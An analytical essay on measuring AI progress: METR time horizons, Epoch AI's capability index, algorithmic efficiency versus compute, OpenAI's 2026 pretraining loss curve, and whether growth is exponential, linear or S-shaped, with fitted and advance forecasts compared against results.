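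Extrapolating the trend is also risky because the shape of the growth curve is uncertain. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. However, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the revised data. They fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Even if the trend were known to be exponential, the horizon might not be proportional to capability.

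### Work that needs judgement

METR can automatically score only tasks with checkable answers, but most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

Length also predicts difficulty less well for some other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In tests of video understanding, the time a task took humans had little relation to whether a model succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

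Agents' performance varies sharply even within computing. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some tasks that would take people weeks, and they had a clear standard to match in the original program. In the same assessment, they were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. The assessment drew partly on eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

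METR's November 2026 update added tasks that resemble the parts of AI research that are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

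Models are improving at this work too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. But these ratings rank performance without measuring the size of the gaps, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time or compare this improvement with the growth in time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

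These results limit what we can conclude about AI in general from the 3.6-month doubling. A program can score METR's main tasks, so the horizon, like the ECI, favours work on which developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, for example, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to such work, but the horizon does not measure how much.

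Data from inside the companies suggest a large gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate, the horizons expected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google sees. The benchmark horizons are estimated from the models' ECI scores rather than measured by METR, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

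If the gap stayed at 33-fold and benchmark horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, performance on internal work would lag benchmark performance by about 18 months but grow just as fast. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a separate trend, especially since employees may assign harder tasks as the models improve.

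## How much of the gain comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

Capability indices and time horizons show what models can do, but not why they have improved. Developers have increased their training compute about fivefold a year while also learning to use it better. The split matters for forecasts. If compute has produced most of the gain, progress should slow when chips, power or money run short, but if better methods have, it could continue on existing hardware.

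### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers compare the two by converting better methods into the compute they save. Suppose a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a given capability, and a year later needs only 2 × 10^23. Its algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If the developer also doubles its actual compute that year, its effective compute rises tenfold, so it can train a model that would have taken ten times its original compute with the old methods. Despite the name, algorithmic efficiency also includes the benefit of better training data.

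Efficiency is easier to measure than capability because it only requires knowing that two models are equally good, which even an ordinal scale can show. If a developer reaches the same level with a fifth of the compute, the gain is the ratio of the two FLOP counts. In practice, researchers rarely find two models that match exactly, so they use a formula to estimate how much compute a match would have required.

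Ho and colleagues derive their estimate from two slopes. The first, *b*, is how much capability rises in a year if training compute stays the same. The second, *g*, is how much it rises if training compute increases tenfold and methods stay the same. A year of better methods is then worth *b*/*g* tenfold increases in compute, which gives

yearly gain in efficiency = 10^(b/g)

The unit of capability cancels out, so the scale's arbitrary zero and unit do not affect the result, which is about sixfold a year, with a wide margin of error.

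A simplified calculation shows how the sixfold figure arises. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. Suppose their compute grew fivefold a year, which is 0.70 of a tenfold increase on a log scale (log₁₀ 5 = 0.70), and that each tenfold increase adds 0.37 units. Compute then accounts for 0.26 units a year (0.70 × 0.37) and methods for the other 0.29. Gaining 0.29 units from compute alone would take about a sixfold increase, because 0.29 / 0.37 = 0.78 and 10^0.78 is about 6.

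The answer is very sensitive to *g*, as the next table shows for the same yearly gain of 0.55 units.

| Assumed gain from ten times more compute | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Implied growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 units | 0.17 | 0.38 | 32× a year |
| 0.37 units | 0.26 | 0.29 | 6× a year |
| 0.50 units | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.5× a year |

*g* is hard to estimate because compute and methods have improved together, but GPT-4.5 offers a rough check. It increased pretraining compute by another factor of ten, according to Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 units above the original GPT-4, and some of that gain must come from two years of better methods. This suggests that *g* is below 0.49 and that efficiency grows by more than about 2.6 times a year. But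 this is only one comparison, and OpenAI probably gave GPT-4.5 little effective reinforcement learning.

Other estimates vary even more. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates for pretraining whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Some researchers pick a level of capability and plot, for each year, the least compute any model used to reach it. With only a handful of models to plot, this has produced growth rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model to all the data, which requires assumptions, such as that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. The essay's author made that assumption in an earlier paper and now accepts that it could have made growth look as much as nine times too fast.

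The essay nevertheless defends an estimate of "several times per year", because different approaches are all consistent with it and some direct comparisons support it. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. The essay's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The figure for later training is mostly judgement, because developers have published too little about its compute to fit a trend.

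### Better data, and methods that need scale

Tenfold growth in efficiency every year is hard to reconcile with how little the design of the models has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are fairly similar networks that came out almost six years apart. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2.

Better data could explain much of the difference. Beren Millidge, a researcher whose argument Epoch AI's essay partly adopts, points out that developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily and add synthetic text, written by other models, for the tasks they want a model to do well. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example is DistilBERT, which learned from BERT and kept 97% of its capability with only 3% as much training compute. The 3% excludes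 the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed, so the apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency is overstated. Data may not be the whole explanation, because some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast growth.

Another possibility is that the savings from a few methods grow as developers use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared LSTMs, an older kind of network, with Transformers, the kind behind current language models. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to Transformers and the new balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann's team recommended.

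When a method's benefit depends on scale, there is more than one correct way to divide the credit between compute and the method. Consider a developer that moves from an LSTM with 10^15 FLOP to a Transformer with 3 × 10^16. To do as well with an LSTM, it would have needed 780 times its original compute (30 × 26). If we count the extra compute first, it contributes a factor of 30 and the new design contributes 26, so compute gets 51% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If we count the new design first, at the original level of compute, it contributes 6.3 and compute contributes the remaining 124, or 72% of the credit.

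The study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so its figure for 10^23 relies on a long extrapolation. That figure implies that efficiency grew 2.2-fold a year, well below the other central estimates. According to the essay, capabilities also kept rising over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which scale cannot explain. Better data is a more natural explanation, and so are the later stages of training, which the study did not cover.

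### OpenAI's loss curve

Loss measures pretraining more directly than benchmark scores do, because those scores also reflect later stages of training and the compute a model uses to answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Base models have finished pretraining but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Pachocki calls loss "log-perplexity".

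OpenAI measured all the models on the same held-out text, a sample of its own code that it kept out of training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that OpenAI had used the same kind of test to forecast GPT-4's loss because the run was too large to tune by trial and error.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The middle column below converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

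| Loss | Typical probability | Model or expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.12, which is more than four years at the old rate would. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

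Loss also fell unevenly in the years before the break. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5.

A simple explanation for the steep fall is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and has since fixed its pretraining problems. The forum user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) connects this with a model nicknamed Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the fall came from a backlog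 of ordinary improvements combined with several increases in compute that OpenAI could have made earlier. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

The scaling laws for pretraining give some support to the idea that 2026 looks so fast partly because the preceding years were so slow. If loss on OpenAI's code falls as the 1/20th power of effective compute, the old rate implies that effective compute grew only about 1.6-fold a year, far below the fivefold growth in actual compute across the leading developers. The new rate implies 40- to 50-fold growth a year, but the average from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 is only three- to fourfold. This conversion is crude, because the exponent comes from ordinary text and ignores any floor on the loss.

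Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in reply to Pachocki, suggests the same thing. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company with no backlog should show a weaker bend. The companies used different texts, so the shapes of the curves can be compared but not their levels.

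### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. A small sample of code may contain many similar passages, and a model that happens to learn that kind of code well would look better than it is.

A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens is another possible source of error. Suppose a passage of code is split into 100 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. If a newer method splits the same passage into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well still has a total loss of 90, but its average is now 1.00. OpenAI switched to a new set of tokens with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If it does not, the switch could have hidden some progress between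 2023 and 2025 and made the later bend look sharper. It could not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

Developers can also lower the loss on code by training on more code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine learning author Sebastian Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous things that could bring further gains. A model trained this way would improve at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at other subjects. The evidence that pretraining improved in 2026 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved seven times as fast.

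The curve plots loss against time, so even perfect measurements would not show how much of the gain came from compute and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If all the models fell on one line, compute would explain the whole improvement. If newer models fell below the line through the older ones, the distance would show how much methods had improved. OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to draw this chart.

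### Equal loss, very different capability

Models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in capability. GPT-4 scores about 125 on the ECI, while GPT-5.2 scores about 153. GPT-4.5 scores about 137, while GPT-5.5 Pro scores 162. The gap in each pair is at least 25 points, or more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 scores are approximate because they were converted from the scale of Ho and colleagues.

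The models that OpenAI reportedly built on GPT-4o allow a closer comparison because they have essentially the same pretraining. The scores below are on the paper's original scale, where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year.

| Model | Base model | Capability | Gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1.77 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Its own, from a much larger pretraining run | 2.09 | 0.32 |
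| o1 | GPT-4o | 2.28 | 0.51 |
| o3 | GPT-4o | 2.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 2.65 | 0.88 |

The larger pretraining run raised capability by 0.32 units, and the work that followed pretraining raised it by up to 0.88. A model 0.88 units better can do tasks about 26 times as long, according to the formula Ho and colleagues use to convert capability into time horizons.

Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic. According to Techkoll's account of the argument, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as the ECI but almost no change in loss. This is partly true by definition, since developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. But it means loss leaves out much of what has made recent models capable. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training.

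Reinforcement learning explains only part of these gains. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning, increased inference compute and had models write out their reasoning, which makes the effects hard to separate. The effects also depend on one another, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning.

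One of Epoch AI's four measures, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration when the other three did. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such settings, which may explain the lack of acceleration. If so, some of the acceleration on other tests reflects training for similar tasks rather than general improvement.

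OpenAI's loss curve bent sharply in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a break. In a note of 5 December that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use a long series of tokens, according to Techkoll. Loss measures only the first ability, while both indices also reflect the second because they let models write as many tokens as they need. If next-token prediction improved faster while the use of long series improved more slowly, the indices could have kept rising at the same pace.

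The timing of earlier accelerations fits this account. The blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI records by company (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) and found that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both accelerations. Scores for a single company are sparse, so the dates are uncertain. If the suggestion is right, a new source of gains raised the pace at each company but did not make it keep accelerating.

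Pretraining may still matter despite these results. In Raschka's description, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. The same reinforcement learning might have achieved much less on a weaker base model, but nobody outside the companies can run that comparison at full scale.

### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and the other techniques as ways of using it. A limit on loss would also capture gains from better methods, which a limit on compute would miss.

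That matters because some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with relatively little compute. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks, the main one being that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

Pachocki acknowledges four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise:

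- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A given loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
- Loss leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve the first problem by testing every company's models on a shared text. The second problem is harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could identify 0.76 as the loss level for groundbreaking mathematics only after it had built the model.

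Developers could also cheat, because a model's loss becomes infinite if it gives even one correct token a probability of zero. A very capable model built never to write the letter Z, for example, would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods in larger models. If a company then broke the limit, or the limit rose, it could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and could lead to a stronger agreement, but they prefer one that also restricts the build-up of unused methods.

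### What compute can take credit for

If actual compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold, and compute accounts for 47% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's newsletter gives an interval of 2 to 50 for the yearly efficiency multiplier, so compute's share could be between 29% and 70%. About half is a reasonable central estimate for the direct contribution of bigger training runs since 2020. The share has probably been lower since 2024. OpenAI drew its gains for 18 months from one base model, and Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years.

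This division understates the contribution of compute, because it counts only the compute used in the training run. Developers also use compute to discover better methods. Suppose a company has ten units of compute. If it uses all ten on one training run with its existing methods, it gets ten units of effective compute. If it instead uses six on experiments that triple its efficiency and four on the run, it gets twelve. The usual accounting would show a 60% fall in training compute, more than offset by better methods. But the company could not have found those methods without the compute it used on experiments. Synthetic data and distillation also depend on compute outside the training run, because synthetic data takes inference compute to generate and distillation requires a larger model to learn from.

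Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate gains from compute and gains from better methods. It counts as a new method because developers barely used it on this scale before 2024, but much of its later contribution came from increasing its compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports sustained log-linear improvement from reinforcement learning, so steady gains there also require exponentially growing compute.

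It is uncertain how fast methods would improve without more compute for experiments. Tom Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), argues that additional labour has recently made research about twice as fast, without running into a shortage of compute. That counts against the strongest claims that experiments limit progress. But Davidson thinks a shortage could still slow research later, especially if many methods help only in larger training runs. A direct test would need a leading developer whose total compute had stopped growing while its research continued, and there is no such developer. Even Anthropic, with its relatively small training runs, has kept increasing its spending on compute, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

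## Is the growth exponential, linear or S-shaped, and can any measure decide?

Since 2024, the best models have gained 14 to 16 points a year on the ECI, which looks linear. Over roughly the same period, the length of task they can finish has doubled about every four months, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct and cover largely the same models.

### One set of results, three shapes

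The two trends are consistent because the ECI tracks roughly the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At 15.5 points a year, horizons should therefore double every 3.9 months, between METR's two recent estimates of 3.6 and 4.3 months. The next table shows the same progress on each scale, using round numbers.

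| Year | ECI | Doublings of the horizon | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 155 | 3 | 8 hours |
| 2 | 170 | 6 | 64 hours |
| 3 | 185 | 9 | 512 hours |

The formulas behind the two measures explain the match. METR measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so a model's ability is also the logarithm of a time. METR then undoes the logarithm to get hours, and the ECI has no such step.

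Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, plots METR's results as the share of tasks each model completes. That share rose along a fairly straight line until about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards, gaining about six percentage points each time the time horizon doubled. It cannot exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if horizons keep doubling. The same test results can therefore produce a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, depending on the measure plotted.

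A forecast of linear growth on the ECI and a forecast of exponential growth in time horizons may be the same forecast in different units. The forecasters disagree about the future only if one of them expects the pace to change.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the pace had already changed by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks and one built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. If the logarithm of the horizon bends upwards, the horizon itself is growing faster than exponentially. In the formulas, *t* is time and the other letters are constants.

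| Curve | Formula | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + b·t | It never changes |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Each type of model has its own constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | It changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) | It rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | It rises by the same amount every year |
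| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It keeps rising, faster for a larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(c·t) | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting each one to the data up to a cut-off date and using it to predict later results. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also tried four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from three companies, and its broad conclusions did not change.

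On the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly accelerated, and splitting reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, but that benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

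The three measures that agree are not independent, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

The test also could not determine which kind of acceleration occurred, because several other upward-bending curves did about as well as the reasoning split on each measure. Suppose the pace rises from 8 to 16 ECI points a year over two years. If it stays at 16, models gain another 48 points in the next three years. If it keeps rising at the same rate, they gain 66. Both curves would fit the first two years well, but the later difference of 18 points is equivalent to a twelvefold difference in the time horizon.

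### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (also titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*), argue that the data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had earlier fitted a logistic curve whose steepest point lay far in the future, but the new fit places that point in the past, on 6 June 2025.

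If growth was steepest in early June 2025, the ceiling of a logistic curve can be estimated, because such a curve is steepest at half its maximum. METR put the time horizon of o3, released in April 2025, at 92 minutes and that of Grok 4, released in July, at 110 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve would therefore have been at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

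Models passed that ceiling almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, which was available when the paper came out but is not in its data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, public models had reached 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, eight times the implied ceiling.

The team's fitting method helps to explain the error. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so an error of 10% counts as 14 minutes for GPT-5 but a fifth of a second for GPT-2. The last few models therefore determined the fit almost entirely. The S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential by this measure, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But METR had chosen its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is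 unfair. They also had too little data to test the curve on models they had not used to fit it.

Their second model treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added to it, and gives each its own S-curve. The steepest points come on 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The team proves that when several such curves are multiplied together and reach their steepest points one after another, the product keeps growing until the last curve flattens. For example, if three technologies in turn each multiply the horizon by ten, it rises a thousandfold and can look like an exponential, although no single technology grew for long. On this view, a forecast of further exponential growth assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving.

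The second model's forecast stayed close to METR's original seven-month trend until July 2026 and then levelled off. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about seven hours in July and ten in November, so the measured 27 hours exceeds both forecasts.

Some evidence also suggests that base models are still improving. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. Under those conditions, models such as GPT-5.5 have a time horizon of only about three minutes, but the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. OpenAI's loss curve fell unusually fast in 2026, which also suggests that pretraining was still producing gains.

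These results rule out the two fitted curves, but not an S-curve with a higher ceiling, which is indistinguishable from an exponential in early data. At 10% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential, a gap far too small to see in METR's data. If a horizon starts out doubling every four months, it takes about 13 months to go from 10% of the ceiling to 50%, where growth is fastest. Growth could therefore look exponential until about a year before it starts to slow.

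### Is there a scale on which capability has a shape?

All these tests assume a good vertical axis, but Lewis argues in an essay that AI capability has none, because nobody has a scale on which each additional unit always means the same amount of improvement.

To measure capability, a test score has to reflect the skill being tested, and that skill has to reflect what people mean by capability. If both relationships are only approximate, the score can still show which of two models is probably better, but they would have to be nearly exact for it to show how much better. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it doesn't follow that the first pupil is 50% better.

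The spacing between ECI scores depends on the index's logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis points out that it fitted the data equally well. The choice between the two makes little difference to the overall trend. Lewis is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, whether it tests chess puzzles, science questions or programming. Without that assumption, the scores only rank the models.

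Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people were less impressed by it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 seem less of a leap, or that sparse data distorted the older scores. Lewis thinks the weaker reaction needs no explanation, because the spacing between scores doesn't measure how impressive a step is.

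The time horizon may not avoid the problem, even though it has a true zero and is measured in familiar units. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. In the figures Lewis uses, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of 719 minutes, an increase of 426 minutes.

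The same thing happens with any exponential, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth put together. On a logarithmic scale, the rise from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5's 293 minutes is about 13 doublings, and the step to Opus 4.6 adds only 1.3 more, a tenth as much.

Lewis concedes that this may be an unfair criticism, since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. Measured by the 80% horizon, the step was only 40% as large as all previous progress, though that is still far more than most people would attribute to one upgrade.

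The essay also offers a reason why horizons might grow exponentially while ability grows steadily. Human working time tends to multiply as tasks get harder. An adult can recall an answer from the times tables in a second but might need weeks of study to answer an exam question for doctoral students in mathematics. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, then a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. The exponential would then partly reflect how human working time increases with difficulty. Some evidence from psychology supports this, since the times people take to complete tasks usually vary by ratios rather than by fixed amounts.

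One argument for using hours as the natural unit is that employers pay for time, and a logarithm hides how much has changed. The same measure would have to apply to people, so a child who grows up to be a mathematician would have improved by many orders of magnitude. An AI system could also be a thousand times better than an average person at some subject without being close to the best human.

A reader's reply to the essay points out that temperature once posed the same problem. Even on the Kelvin scale, equal steps are not obviously equal in every sense that matters, since cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists settled on a scale because it worked well in their theories. Lewis accepts the comparison and mentions that mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed until better theory reconciled them. But AI research has no equivalent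 of freezing and boiling points for checking its instruments.

Lewis thinks some scales are better than others. People can often rank gaps as well as levels. Most would agree, for example, that the difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is larger than the difference between the United States and Iceland. By the same kind of judgement, capability is closer to a linear function of the ECI than to the ECI raised to the 250th power. We can use such rough judgements to rule out absurd scales, but not to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

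I think the argument about choice of scale is right for capability in general but much weaker against claims about a named measure. The statement "AI is growing exponentially" is a finding only if the speaker specifies what is growing. The finding that horizons on METR's tasks have grown exponentially is well supported, and no choice of scale can overturn it.

### Did the models speed up, or did the tests change?

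The ECI and the time horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024, but Lewis suggests that they may share a fault, so one may not confirm the other. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, as did many new benchmarks focused on mathematics, programming and problems with many steps, which reasoning models do best. The measured acceleration may therefore partly reflect a change in what was tested.

Lewis finds some signs of this in the fitted slopes, which show how sharply each benchmark separates models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Without the penalty on extreme values in Epoch AI's fitting method, the ratio is about two. The ECI formula allows for different slopes but uses only one number for each model's ability, so a particular strength on reasoning tests can look like a general improvement.

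METR's original collection also combines two sets of tasks, with 66 very short software tasks in one and longer tasks in the other. Growth steepens when models complete about a quarter of all the tasks, which is roughly when they have completed the short ones. Small improvements affect longer tasks more because those tasks have more steps. A single curve does not fit both kinds of task well, as an edit to the data shows. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

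WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so its mix of tests did not change in this way, and it shows no acceleration, as Lewis's hypothesis predicts. But Epoch AI's explanation, that developers did not train their models for such restricted conditions, predicts the same result.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become sharper, and the formula may have correctly allowed for this. Older benchmarks might also have shallow fitted slopes only because most models tested on them score close to 100%. Lewis did not refit the index on older or newer benchmarks alone, because sparser data could hide a real change in pace.

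The best evidence for a real acceleration is nostalgebraist's comparison of companies, in which OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If new tests had caused the change, both companies should have sped up at about the same date, and if the scale were stretched above a certain level, both should have sped up on reaching that level. The two accelerations seem to differ in both date and level, since OpenAI's o1 scored 143 in 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 in late 2025, but the data for each company are sparse.

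Stretching the vertical axis can bend or straighten a growth curve, but it cannot change how long each group of models took to get from one level to another. Without written reasoning, models took about seven years to progress from a horizon of a few seconds to one of three minutes. On METR's tasks, where models can reason in writing, the same progress took about four years, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it holds whether capability is proportional to the horizon, to its logarithm or to anything else that rises with it.

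### Forecasts fixed in advance

A forecast is a stricter test than a fit because nobody can adjust it after the results are known. The table compares several forecasts of METR's 50% horizon with what happened. The first two rows are calculations from published trends.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, February 2026 | Never above about 3.3 hours | 27 hours by November 2026 |
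| METR's seven-month doubling, extended from GPT-5 | About 10 hours by November 2026 | 27 hours |
| Fast-progress scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours by November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours by November |

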